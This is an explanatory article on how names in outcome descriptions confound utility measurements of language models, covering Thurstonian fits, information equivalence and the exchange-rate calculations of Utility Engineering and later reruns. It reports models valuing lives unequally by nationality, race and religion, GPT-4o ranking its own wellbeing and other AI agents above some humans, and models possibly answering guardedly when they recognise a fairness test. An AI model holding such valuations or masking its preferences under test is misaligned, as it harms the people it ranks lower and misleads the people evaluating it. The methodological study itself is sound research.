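# Demographic cues in names as a confound when measuring how language models value outcomes

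## Names in the outcomes put to language models

Asking a language model directly what it values reveals little, because its answers may deny any favouritism that its choices show. Researchers therefore use a method from psychology and economics. They describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and give higher scores to outcomes the model chooses more often. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 23 language models. Later work has applied it to narrower subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses it to study theories of education, and the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes how Ren and colleagues used it to compare conversations that a model had gone through.

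The described states of affairs are called outcomes, and the numbers are their fitted utilities. Many outcomes involve a person, whom the writer may choose to name. Replacing "a patient" with a name makes the patient a particular person, but it also suggests that the patient is, for example, a woman, Muslim, or from a certain part of the world. If the fitted utility changes, either the added specificity or the demographic cue could be the cause.

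In this literature, words such as "prefer" and "value" mean that a model's choices look as if they came from a ranking, whatever happens inside the model.

### How researchers collect the choices

An outcome set is a list of short sentences. The main set in *Utility Engineering* has 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" through a 10% fall in global poverty to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. For questions about quantities, Mazeika and colleagues filled in the template "N units of X", where X could be the people of a country, an animal species or a specific person. They used the answers to calculate exchange rates between lives, meaning how many lives of one group have the same fitted utility as one life of another.

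Mazeika and colleagues use a pairwise forced choice. They show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with one letter, so it cannot call the two equal. They ask each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, using a sampling setting that lets the answers vary. They treat the share of answers that favour an outcome as the probability that the model chooses it.

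Both orders are necessary because models have a position bias, meaning they tend to pick an option based on its place in the list or its letter. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models choose which of two first names best fitted a sentence. Using a statistical model, they estimated the odds of picking the first-listed name at between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. Position influenced the choice more than any attribute of the names did.

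Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a sign of indifference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" whether that option was $3,000 or a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices. The interpretation is plausible, but averaging can hide small effects of names. A model that slightly prefers one patient but still answers "A" all 20 times produces the same even split as a model with no preference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a variant that should lose less of this information because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers instead of counting sampled replies.

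Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. In the NeurIPS version of their study, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965. They fitted a rough first model to a random selection of pairs, then kept adding pairs, giving priority to outcomes that had few comparisons so far and whose fitted averages were close together. Two versions of a sentence that differ only in the patient's name will tend to have similar averages, so this rule makes it more likely that the language model is shown them side by side, where the difference is hard to miss.

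### From choices to fitted utilities

The model that turns choices into numbers goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. It belongs to the family of random-utility models, which assume that each outcome has an average utility plus some noise. In the Thurstonian version the noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

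P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy are the average utilities of the two outcomes, and "fitted utility" refers to these averages. σx and σy are the spread of the noise around each average. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given number. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ is close to 1 for large positive numbers.

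Suppose that at each question the model draws a utility for x and, independently, a utility for y, each from a normal distribution, and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between the two draws is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The formula above gives the probability that this difference is greater than zero.

With both spreads equal to 1, a gap of 0.5 between the averages gives x about 64% of the choices, a gap of 1 gives it 76%, and a gap of 2 gives it 92%. If both spreads double, a gap of 1 gives x only 64%. The predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every average, or multiply all averages and spreads by the same positive number. A fitted utility of 0.8 is therefore meaningful only in terms of its distance from other utilities in the same fit.

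To fit the utilities, a computer searches for the averages and spreads whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed shares. For 500 outcomes, this means finding 1,000 numbers. Researchers then test the result on pairs they left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same utility model to random answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 more fits, all above 85%.

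*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets the spread σ to 1 for all 500 of its items instead of estimating it, and fits only the averages to 12,500 comparisons. This is simpler, but if a name made a model's choices more erratic without changing how attractive the outcome was on average, the fit could reflect that change only in the averages.

Researchers disagree about whether one average per outcome can describe a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to compare cities, isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They varied the wording, the order and the option labels. They then tested a consequence of random-utility models with equal noise, which is that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should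 beat z at least as often as the winner does in the more lopsided of those two contests. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows, even within a single wording and order. A Thurstonian model with a separate σ for each outcome can also break it, so this result is mainly evidence against the equal-noise version. Cycles are evidence against both, because no set of averages can reproduce them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

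Chawla and colleagues propose that such models mix several internally consistent rankings. On the car dilemmas, it took one ranking to account for the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for those of DeepSeek-R1 14B. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models they tested. A fitted utility probably summarizes some models' preferences fairly well and others' poorly. It deserves particular caution when the outcomes differ in who the people are, because the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman arose in that kind of comparison. If a model mixes rankings, a name could raise an outcome in one and lower it in another, and the fitted utility would show only the net effect.

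### One outcome at three levels of detail

Consider three ways to write the same good news:

1. "a patient is cured"
2. "a 40-year-old patient is cured"
3. "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured"

The second sentence adds the patient's age. This may well affect how a model values the outcome, since a younger patient has more years to gain, but the age is explicit and a researcher can vary it at will. The third sentence keeps the age and adds a name, which makes the patient a particular individual. A reader can also infer from the name alone that the patient is very likely a woman from a Muslim family with roots in the Middle East, South Asia or Africa, and a reader who pictures an American hospital may take her for an immigrant.

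A demographic cue is anything in a description from which a reader infers a person's gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion. An explicit label such as "a Muslim woman" states the group, while a name leaves the reader to infer it. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, human raters identified the race that the researchers meant a name to signal in every rating, and the intended gender in 97.3%. They also inferred traits that the researchers had not meant to signal, taking bearers of Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings and assigning Black-coded names a lower socioeconomic status in 56%, against none for White-coded names. These figures do not cover Arabic names, but "Fatima Hassan" would probably prompt similar guesses.

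Suppose a fit puts the third sentence 0.3 above the second. One explanation is a vividness effect, the change in an outcome's valuation that comes from presenting a particular, concrete person, whatever their group. "Emily Clark, 40" would have produced this effect too. The other explanation is a group effect, the change that comes from the group the cue signals. The two effects can also work in opposite directions. For example, a vividness effect of 0.5 and a group effect of −0.2 add up to the same 0.3. A difference of zero could likewise come from two effects of equal size and opposite sign. The name is a confound because a researcher who adds it to make the patient concrete also signals a group, and the fitted utility reflects only the sum of the two effects.

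Both definitions have a weakness. A group effect is a change relative to something, but the patient in the second sentence has no stated group. If a model defaults to a particular kind of patient, say a white American man, the comparison is between Fatima Hassan and him. The vividness effect may include more than vividness. Mazeika and colleagues concede that their outcomes describe the world relative to an unstated baseline, so a model that treats cancer as already cured might give "cancer has been cured" a low utility. "A patient is cured" is a similar case, because it is true somewhere every day, whereas "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured" reports one more event. That difference could explain some of the rise between the sentences, and because any name would produce it, the definition counts it as part of the vividness effect. Mazeika and colleagues saw little distortion from baselines in practice,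 but they were concerned with comparing different models, and the comparison here is between two wordings given to the same model.

### Why researchers write concrete outcomes

A simple remedy for the problems with names would be to write "a patient" throughout. Survey researchers have argued for decades over a similar choice between abstract and detailed scenarios. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument for detail, which is that people fill in the blanks in abstract scenarios differently, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real situation. The argument against detail is that it calls up memories and associations the experimenter cannot control. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found writers on each side who held that the other side's scenarios left more to the respondent's imagination.

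Brutger and colleagues then repeated three known political science experiments with more and less detail. Extra context weakened the effects, apparently because the human respondents remembered the crucial information less well. Whether the actors were real or invented made little difference in most comparisons. The weakening may not carry over to language models, which are unlikely to have trouble recalling two short sentences.

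Their distinction between filler and charged details is more useful here. Filler details, such as a president's favourite highway, have no bearing on the answer, while charged details can change it in a way the researcher did not intend. A patient's name is a charged detail, though it looks like filler.

Researchers who study language models have another reason to make outcomes concrete. Their practical concern is how a model will treat people when it sorts applications or advises a hospital. Those people have names, so outcomes that never mention a name would leave this untested.

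### Whose name it is

A name in a conversation with a language model can belong to the user or to someone the text is about. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) supplies the user's name with lines such as "My name is" followed by a first name, or with a note to the model. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), the researchers wrote 211 short biographies and had models annotate pairs that differed only in the name of the person described.

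Fatima Hassan is described in only one of the two options, so her name can affect the model's choice directly. A user's name is in neither option and can affect the choice only by changing what the model assumes about the user, such as which reply they would like to hear. Experiments on users' names are therefore weak evidence of the value a model's choices assign to a named patient, even when they find large differences.

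A celebrity's name conveys much more than demographic cues. Mazeika and colleagues compared years of healthy life for particular individuals, among them Malala Yousafzai, Beyoncé, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, all of whom appear often in language models' training data. Yousafzai is known for her Nobel Peace Prize and her campaign for girls' schooling, so if a model ranks her high, the fact that she is a Muslim woman may have contributed nothing. An invented name such as "Fatima Hassan" is meant to refer to nobody in particular, so a model has only the name's associations to go on. However, an ordinary combination of first name and surname may happen to belong to a public figure, and researchers who invent patients would do well to check.

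Names of private individuals also appear in *Utility Engineering*, though less conspicuously. To test whether models value some states as steps towards others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote small scenarios, including one in which Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not. Bob is a placeholder there, and both options concern him, so his name cannot affect the choice between them. If an outcome involving Bob were instead compared with a kayak or a cured patient, his name could affect the choice, because it suggests a man, probably from an English-speaking country.

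## What a name signals and how it enters a fitted utility

Take the outcome "a 40-year-old patient is cured" and put a named person of the same age in the patient's place. The name can move the fitted utility in several ways at once, so it helps to give each of them its own term:

μ = β + V + G + S + Q + I

- β is the fitted utility of the bare outcome, before anyone adds a name.
- V is the vividness effect, which is the same for every name. Its best-known counterpart in people is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific described victim than to victims described by statistics.
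- G is the group effect, which depends on the group that the name suggests.
- S covers the name's other signals, such as social class, age, competence and familiarity.
- Q is the quirk of the particular name, meaning whatever remains once the other terms have done their work.
- I is the interaction of vividness with group. A model's choices might respond strongly to a concrete patient from one group and hardly at all to an equally concrete patient from another.

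A researcher who fits utilities for one bare sentence and one named sentence learns a single number, μ − β, which is the sum of five unknowns.

A workable rule for separating G from S is to count towards G whatever a reader would infer from the group alone, and towards S only what the name adds. For example, a model may treat a woman called Latoya as poor because it infers that she is Black and associates Black Americans with poverty, or because its training text linked the name itself to poor families. The label "a Black woman" can prompt only the first association, so the first counts towards G and the second towards S.

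Quirks can be substantial when a name belongs to somebody famous. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), language models rated job applicants whose profiles contained little evidence. Giving an applicant the exact name of a prominent public figure raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The increase for Gemini recurred in a held-out sample, while the one for Luna was in the same direction but less certain. Because these are ratings of suitability, they show that a particular name can have its own effect, but not how large Q would be in a fitted utility.

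### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fits utilities to five versions of one outcome and gets these invented numbers:

| How the sentence describes the patient | Fitted utility |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0.00 |
| Name from group A | 0.50 |
| Name from group B | 0.20 |
| Label "A" | 0.20 |
| Label "B" | −0.10 |

A researcher measuring the effect of concreteness would report a "vividness effect" of 0.50 if they happened to pick a name from group A, and 0.20 if they picked one from group B. Each figure includes a group effect. The average over the two groups is 0.35, and the difference between them, the group contrast, is 0.30.

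The labels give the same contrast, 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. Labels lack the quirks of particular names, so if S or Q had produced the contrast between the names, the match with the labels would be a coincidence.

Treating the average of 0.35 as the vividness effect still assumes that the anonymous patient sits midway between the two groups. The labels average 0.05 instead of zero, which has two possible explanations. If a label adds no vividness, 0.05 is the distance between the midpoint of the groups and the model's default patient when the sentence mentions no group. The vividness effect of a name is then 0.30, and the anonymous patient is equivalent to a blend of one-third A and two-thirds B, because ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅔ × (−0.10) = 0. Alternatively, any added detail may raise an outcome slightly, in which case the label itself causes the 0.05 and the vividness effect of a name is 0.35. Both explanations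 fit the five numbers equally well.

### A contrast that appears only with names

Now set both labels to 0.05 and leave the names as they were. The contrast between the names is still 0.30, but the contrast between the labels is zero. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a bias which it conceals when the group is explicit. Other readings fit the same numbers:

| Reading | What would produce the numbers | What would support it |
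|---|---|---|
| Guarded response | The group matters, but an explicit label prompts an even-handed answer | The label contrast returns when other content makes the label less conspicuous |
| Other signals | The names differ in class, age or familiarity | The contrast shrinks between names that are alike in these respects |
| Quirk | One of the two names is unusual | The contrast disappears with other names from the same groups |
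| Interaction | Group matters only for a concrete person | The contrast appears when labelled patients gain concrete details other than a name |
| Mismatched cues | The names suggest something narrower than the labels, such as foreign birth | A label that states the narrower trait reproduces the contrast |
| Chance | Sampling error in the fit | The contrast fails to recur in a second run |

Developers train chat models to respond carefully to protected attributes, so stating a patient's race may prompt a guarded response where a name would not. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) set out to test this idea. It gave four open-weight models six cases of acute pain, with the patient's race and sex either stated or conveyed only by the name. No difference between patients survived correction for multiple comparisons in either version.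 These models therefore showed no name-only difference for a guarded response to explain, although the test could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids. Medical facts also constrain pain ratings and prescriptions more than they constrain a bare preference between two outcomes.

### Information equivalence

Political scientists ran into the same problem in surveys. In a typical experiment, some respondents read that a country developing nuclear weapons is a democracy, others read that it is not, and all of them say whether they would support attacking it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but they can still imagine different countries. Those told it is a democracy may also picture it as richer, more European and friendlier to the United States.

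Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the missing assumption formally. Let Z be the wording that the experimenter varies, with the values 0 and 1, and let B be a reader's beliefs about the background of the scenario. The two wordings are information equivalent if

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every reader. If this fails, the difference in answers need not resemble the effect of the belief that the experimenter meant to change. It could even have the opposite sign.

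Dafoe and colleagues predict how the assumption will fail by supposing that readers know roughly which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. They tested this on 3,080 Americans, asking about ten background features of the nuclear-armed country, such as its region, religion and trade with the United States. With the plain wording, beliefs differed on all ten in the predicted direction. Asking respondents to treat the scenario as abstract did little to reduce these differences.

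In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues asked respondents to consider a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya, holding the number and age of her children constant. The name affected what respondents believed about the applicant's background. A second version added an assessment of the applicant as a worker, either "Poor" or "Excellent", which brought beliefs about matters such as work experience closer together. The name still affected beliefs about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. The samples were small, with 156 people in the first version and 312 in the second.

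In the notation above, Z is the name, and the unwanted differences in B contribute to S. Comparing a named patient with an anonymous one has the same weakness, because adding any name changes what a reader believes about the patient's background.

Stating more details only partly solves the problem. It fixes beliefs about those details and some closely related traits, but it can increase the confounding from other beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting the nuclear scenario in the Middle East would strengthen the link readers draw between democracy and religion, because the two are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Stating that a patient is a refugee could cause a similar problem with names. That detail would fit Fatima Hassan but seem odd for Emily Clark, which could prompt new guesses about her.

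Their preferred remedy is to write a chance event into the scenario. A respondent who reads that a company allocates childcare places by lottery has less reason to infer anything about the company from one employee winning a place. They acknowledge that such an event is hard to imagine for race, because no lottery assigns it.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same failure in a language model. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. When they asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left open, it gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product if the current price was higher. As the price rose, its simulated purchases first increased and then fell, whereas human respondents only bought less. Adding demographic details about the shopper improved the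 model's demand curve but did not fully correct it, and adding details about competing products led the model to give those details more weight than a real shopper would.

Revealing the design of the experiment in the prompt did help in every model Gui and Toubia tested. For names, this would mean telling the model that the patient's name was drawn at random from a list. Such a notice might well weaken inferences about class, but it would also let the model know that names are under study, which could prompt the guarded answers that researchers use names to avoid. Gui and Toubia wanted a realistic imitation of human shoppers, so their success does not show that the same notice would reveal how a model itself values a patient.

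### What names signal to people

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on what names convey. Its five surveys collected 151,899 judgements on 1,000 combinations of first name and surname from 11,530 respondents in the United States.

Three of the surveys used 400 names, made by crossing ten first names with ten surnames in each of four groups. Respondents guessed each person's education and income, and on both measures they placed White and Asian names highest, Black names lower, and Hispanic names lowest. They had just answered a question about race, which could have pushed them towards stereotypes. In a fourth survey, 5,631 respondents judged only social class, using 600 names, and the order was similar. On average, they placed White names between middle and upper class, Black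 names between middle and lower or working class, and Hispanic names slightly below Black names.

The fifth survey is the most relevant to outcome descriptions because it provided one of the facts that people otherwise guess, the person's education. Its 1,858 respondents read that a person with a White or Black name had a high school degree, a public university bachelor's degree or an Ivy League bachelor's degree, and then chose the person's class. They still put people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but still statistically significant.

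A name therefore still signals class when a degree is stated. Respondents may have taken the degree into account, but class also depends on family background and wealth, and a reader who knows that these differ between Black and White graduates in the United States may keep using the name as a clue. Similarly, writing "Fatima Hassan, a teacher" would narrow a reader's guesses about her, but they would still differ from the guesses about "Emily Clark, a teacher".

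Two studies of legislators disagree on whether such guesses influence behaviour. Both used correspondence audits, in which researchers write to officials under invented names and count the replies. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* used public records to measure what each name could signal about socioeconomic status and political resources, and found no evidence that legislators responded to this information. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) instead measured how survey respondents perceived the names. The names changed perceptions of minority status, class and migrant status, and low perceived class was related to reply rates across and within racial categories.

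The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. Crabtree and colleagues argue that Americans often misjudge economic reality, so records of who has a name are a poor guide to what readers imagine about that person. That favours the study of perceptions, though that study covered only twelve names, all men's. A language model learns from text that contains both facts about people and misjudgements of them, so neither records nor perceptions are an obvious proxy for what a model infers from a name.

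The class and race signals in a name can be separated to some degree. *What's in a Name?*, a study by Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt of how American schools recommend pupils for advanced courses, lists names that share a race and gender but differ in class connotation. Janae Banks has a high class connotation and Tamika Banks a low one. Among the White male names, Spencer Larsen has a high one and Edwin Becker a low one. A researcher could use such names to hold class roughly constant.

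Crabtree and colleagues caution that removing S is not always the right aim. If people discriminate against Black applicants partly because they assume these applicants are poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing its effect would understate the problem. The right approach for fitted utilities also depends on the question. Testing whether a model values ethnic groups differently requires removing the effect of S, while predicting how a hospital's model will treat patients with certain names requires the combined effect of G, S and I for the names those patients actually have.

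### What names signal to language models

A signal can enter S only if the model picks it up, and models differ in which signals they pick up. *AgentFairBench* had four language models judge the same 30 names as its human raters. One model assigned lower status to 93% of the Black-coded names and another, from the Qwen family, to none. No model assigned lower status to a White-coded name. Foreign birth was a steadier signal in the two models for which the paper reports it. Those models judged Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, and other names in at most 10%.

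Researchers can easily misjudge the remaining signals. In the same exercise, the researchers expected White-coded names to be the easiest to pronounce, but their ten human raters found Black-coded names easiest, at 4.89 against 4.60 for White-coded names. The raters found the Black-coded names less familiar, however, so ease and familiarity would affect a model's choices in opposite directions if it responded to both.

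The age a name suggests and the name's popularity also matter, at least for small models. Bhetwal and colleagues drew the names for their sentence-fitting task from American birth records of the 1980s and the 2010s. The more popular name had an advantage in all five models, and the 1980s name had an advantage in four. Part of the older names' advantage may come from the sentences, several of which concerned taxes, retirement savings or a 45th birthday, where an older name is the sensible choice. Choosing a name that fits a sentence is also a different task from choosing whom to cure. A good reason to state an age, as in "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured", is that it should remove most of the name's age signal.

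Finding an association in a model does not establish that it affects the model's choices. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction for surnames. A model that links a surname to an elite university shows only a status association. Similarly, a researcher can ask a model to guess a patient's income, and guesses that differ between names would reveal a failure of information equivalence. Only the model's choices can show whether those guesses shift the fitted utility, and in which direction. The model could favour curing a patient it takes to be rich, but it could just as well favour one it takes to be poor.

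### No neutral name and no neutral patient

Choosing a neutral name does not solve the problem of demographic cues. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian et al., 2024) explains that names single out individuals and also sort them into categories that matter in a society. "Alex Smith" leaves the gender open but suggests an English-speaking country. Initials hide more, but "J. S., 40, is cured" is hardly more vivid than "a 40-year-old patient is cured". A made-up name such as "Zorvex" avoids every real group but suggests that the patient is a science fiction character. A name is vivid largely because it resembles the names of real people, who belong to groups.

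The anonymous patient is not neutral either. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reviews experiments in which listeners took grammatically masculine words to refer to men even when told to read them as generic. It also describes scholarship on whiteness as an unmarked norm, from which other identities stand out. The study itself examines the people that two commercial image generators draw when a prompt mentions no gender or skin tone. A default group is less certain when a language model compares "a patient is cured" with a kayak, because the model can leave the patient's gender and skin tone open, while an image generator has to draw a person with some appearance. However, the results of Gui and Toubia suggest that models do fill in unstated details.

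If the model assumes a default group for the anonymous patient, the measured effect of adding a name from group A is V + (G_A − G_default), plus the name's other terms. A name from the default group would give the cleanest estimate of V, but the researcher would need to know which group that is. The default may also change with the outcome. A model could assume one kind of patient for sickle cell disease and another for skin cancer, so the same name could shift the two outcomes' utilities by different amounts without any change in how the model values the groups.

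### Why more samples do not help

In a set of 500 outcomes where every patient keeps the same name throughout, Fatima Hassan might always recover from pneumonia and Emily Clark might always receive a kidney. Asking each question 200 times instead of 20 would estimate both utilities more precisely, but μ for the pneumonia outcome would still include Fatima Hassan's V, G, S, Q and I.

Testing the fit on held-out pairs would not reveal this confound, because Fatima Hassan has pneumonia in those pairs too. Her name affects those choices the same way it affected the choices used for fitting, so it helps the prediction.

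The same problem affects group contrasts. Suppose that S and Q together vary between names of the same group with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a researcher uses m names per group, drawn at random. Even with unlimited samples, the standard error of the contrast between two groups is

0.15 × √(2/m)

With one name per group this is 0.21, so the contrast of 0.30 in the worked example could easily come from the two names the researcher happened to pick. The 0.21 falls to 0.15 with two names per group, the number that Young and Matthews used, and to 0.07 with ten. The figure of 0.15 for the spread within a group is invented, but names within a group do differ. In the first three surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, the perceived education of seven of the 40 first names, including Richard, Tanisha and Thanh, differed significantly from the average for their group, when chance alone would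 produce about two.

Using more names averages out only the signals that vary within a group. If a model associates most Black-coded names with a lower social class, averaging over a hundred of them will preserve that association. Removing a shared signal requires names from different groups that match in the other traits they signal.

### Where a cue matters most

A name's effect on choices depends on how close the two outcomes' utilities are without it. Suppose the noise scale in the Thurstonian formula, √(σx² + σy²), is 1 and a name raises one outcome's utility by 0.2.

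| Gap before the name | Choices before | Choices after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 points |

The bell curve is tallest in the middle, so the same shift changes the probability of a choice much more when the gap in utility is near zero. A name can therefore decide a noticeable share of the choices between two patients, even if it changes nothing when the choice is between a cured patient and a kayak. *AgentFairBench* similarly makes borderline cases its largest group of profiles, 20 out of 48, because a clearly unqualified applicant will fail under any name.

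Percentage points can understate the effect when one outcome is already chosen almost every time. If the favoured outcome goes from 97.7% to 98.6%, the other drops from 2.3% to 1.4%, so it is chosen about two-fifths less often. This could matter in a system that makes millions of decisions, but it would hardly matter in a fit based on 20 answers per pair.

Twenty answers are also too few to detect the 7.9-point shift at the centre. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error of a share based on 20 independent answers is about 11 percentage points, and it takes about 160 answers to reduce it to half the size of the shift. The fit compensates by pooling many pairs that involve the same outcome, and the sampling rule of Mazeika and colleagues favours pairs with close utilities, where each answer is most informative.

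However, there are two kinds of near-tie, and they may give different results. In a transparent comparison, two patients differ only in the demographic cue, and a model may recognize the comparison as a test of fairness. In a disguised comparison, the outcomes also differ in other ways but happen to be about equally attractive, such as a cure for Fatima Hassan and a scholarship for Emily Clark. The arithmetic above does not distinguish between the two kinds. If a model gives guarded answers to transparent comparisons, a fit that relies on them will understate the name's effect elsewhere.

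### From a shift in utility to a number of lives

Small shifts can look dramatic once researchers convert them into exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good,

U(N) = a·ln N + b

where N is the quantity, such as a number of lives or of years in good health, and a and b are constants for that good. The logarithm means that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility.

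Suppose that the curves for groups A and B have the same slope a, and that the curve for A lies higher by δ. To find how many lives from B match N lives from A, set the two utilities equal:

a·ln N_B + b = a·ln N_A + b + δ

Subtracting b and dividing by a gives ln N_B = ln N_A + δ/a, and therefore

N_B = N_A × exp(δ/a)

With δ = 0.30 and a = 0.5, the factor is exp(0.6), or 1.82, so a reader would conclude that the model values one life from A as much as 1.82 lives from B. That factor comes from the modest difference in the worked example, which at a noise scale of 1 leads the model to choose the patient from A in 62% of direct comparisons.

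The factor depends on the slope a as much as on the shift δ. With δ at 0.30, the factor is 1.35 when a is 1, 3.3 when a is 0.25, and 20 when a is 0.1. When a is small, the model's choices respond little to the number of lives, so it takes many extra lives to offset even a slight preference. A large exchange rate can therefore reflect low sensitivity to the number of lives more than a strong preference between groups. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That ratio requires δ/a to be 2.3, which could mean a shift of 1.15 with a slope of 0.5 or a shift of 0.23 with a slope of 0.1.

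Errors grow in the same way. If the researcher used one name per group and names vary as in the previous calculation, the 95% interval for δ runs from about −0.12 to 0.72. The corresponding exchange rates run from 0.8 to 4.2, so the researcher could not tell which group the model favours.

Mazeika and colleagues drop a good from the analysis when the mean squared error of its curve exceeds 0.05. This removes goods whose utilities do not follow a logarithm, but it does not detect a name that raises every point on the curve by the same amount, because that shift changes b and leaves the error unchanged.

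Researchers cannot calculate exchange rates between named people by varying the number of lives, because each name refers to one person. They can instead vary the years of healthy life that the person receives, as Mazeika and colleagues did for celebrities. The name then appears at every quantity. If it affects the response to additional years as well as the starting level, the slopes differ between people, and the exchange rate depends on the number of years at which researchers calculate it. No single figure then describes how the model values Fatima Hassan relative to Emily Clark.

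## Experiments that state the group outright

If a model chooses differently between labels such as "a man" and "a woman", names that suggest the same groups could produce a similar difference in its fitted utilities. A model that gives guarded answers to labels may still treat the matching names differently. Experiments with labels therefore suggest which group effects to look for in names, but the effects of names could be larger.

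### Exchange rates between lives

To compare nationalities, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it preferred that some number of people from one country survive a terminal illness or that some number from another country do. They first fitted a separate utility to every combination of country and number, so the fit did not require 100 lives to rank above ten. They then fitted the logarithmic curves and calculated exchange rates. They combined the calculations in both directions, which makes the rate from A to B the reciprocal of the rate from B to A and lets one country, Japan, serve as the reference for all the others.

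GPT-4o ranked lives in Nigeria highest, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and, last, the United States. Pirate Wires, an online magazine that republished a later rerun of the experiment, put the value of a Nigerian life in this ranking at roughly 20 times that of an American life. By the same method, one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives.

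The ranking of countries runs roughly from poorest to richest. A model could produce it without favouring any nationality, for example by assuming that a typical Nigerian patient is younger than a typical Japanese one and has more years to gain. That would violate information equivalence. Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, later said the team had tested a version with the words "who would otherwise die" to check whether differences in health care distorted the answers. The sizes of the utilities changed little. The phrase rules out patients who would have recovered anyway, but it does not specify the patients' ages.

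In the separate experiment on years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o's fitted utilities were higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American, and higher for the wellbeing of other AI agents than for that of some humans. The people named were public figures, so their reputations may explain their rankings.

Even the comparison between GPT-4o and humans depends on how the prompt describes the model. A critic who ran a smaller version of the experiment on GPT-4o mini found that healthy years for "you" had a much higher utility than the same years for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant, though both phrases refer to the same system.

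The comparisons between countries and religions use no personal names, and none of the 20 sample outcomes in the study's appendix names a private person. One mentions David Hume as the author of a treatise, and another has an unnamed "famous athlete" set a record. The best-known exchange rates were therefore measured with explicit group labels, and any conclusion about a named patient such as Fatima Hassan is an extrapolation.

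### Newer models and the choice of label

The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) applied the method to newer models from six developers in October 2025, using labels for race, sex, religion and immigration status. Most of the models gave white people the lowest value by a wide margin:

- OpenAI's GPT-5 treated the other racial groups almost equally but valued white lives at one-twentieth of theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results.
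- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at one-eighth of a Black life and one-eighteenth of a South Asian life.
- xAI's Grok 4 Fast was the exception, with roughly equal values across race and sex.

The gaps between women and men were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one man about two-thirds as much as one woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked religious groups in an order close to GPT-4o's, with Jewish lives first and Christian lives last. Its ratios were smaller for religion than for race.

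The immigration results are the most useful for interpreting labels, because two of the labels, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", refer to essentially the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked undocumented immigrants highest of the groups compared, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans. It ranked illegal aliens second from last, ahead only of US immigration enforcement (ICE) agents.

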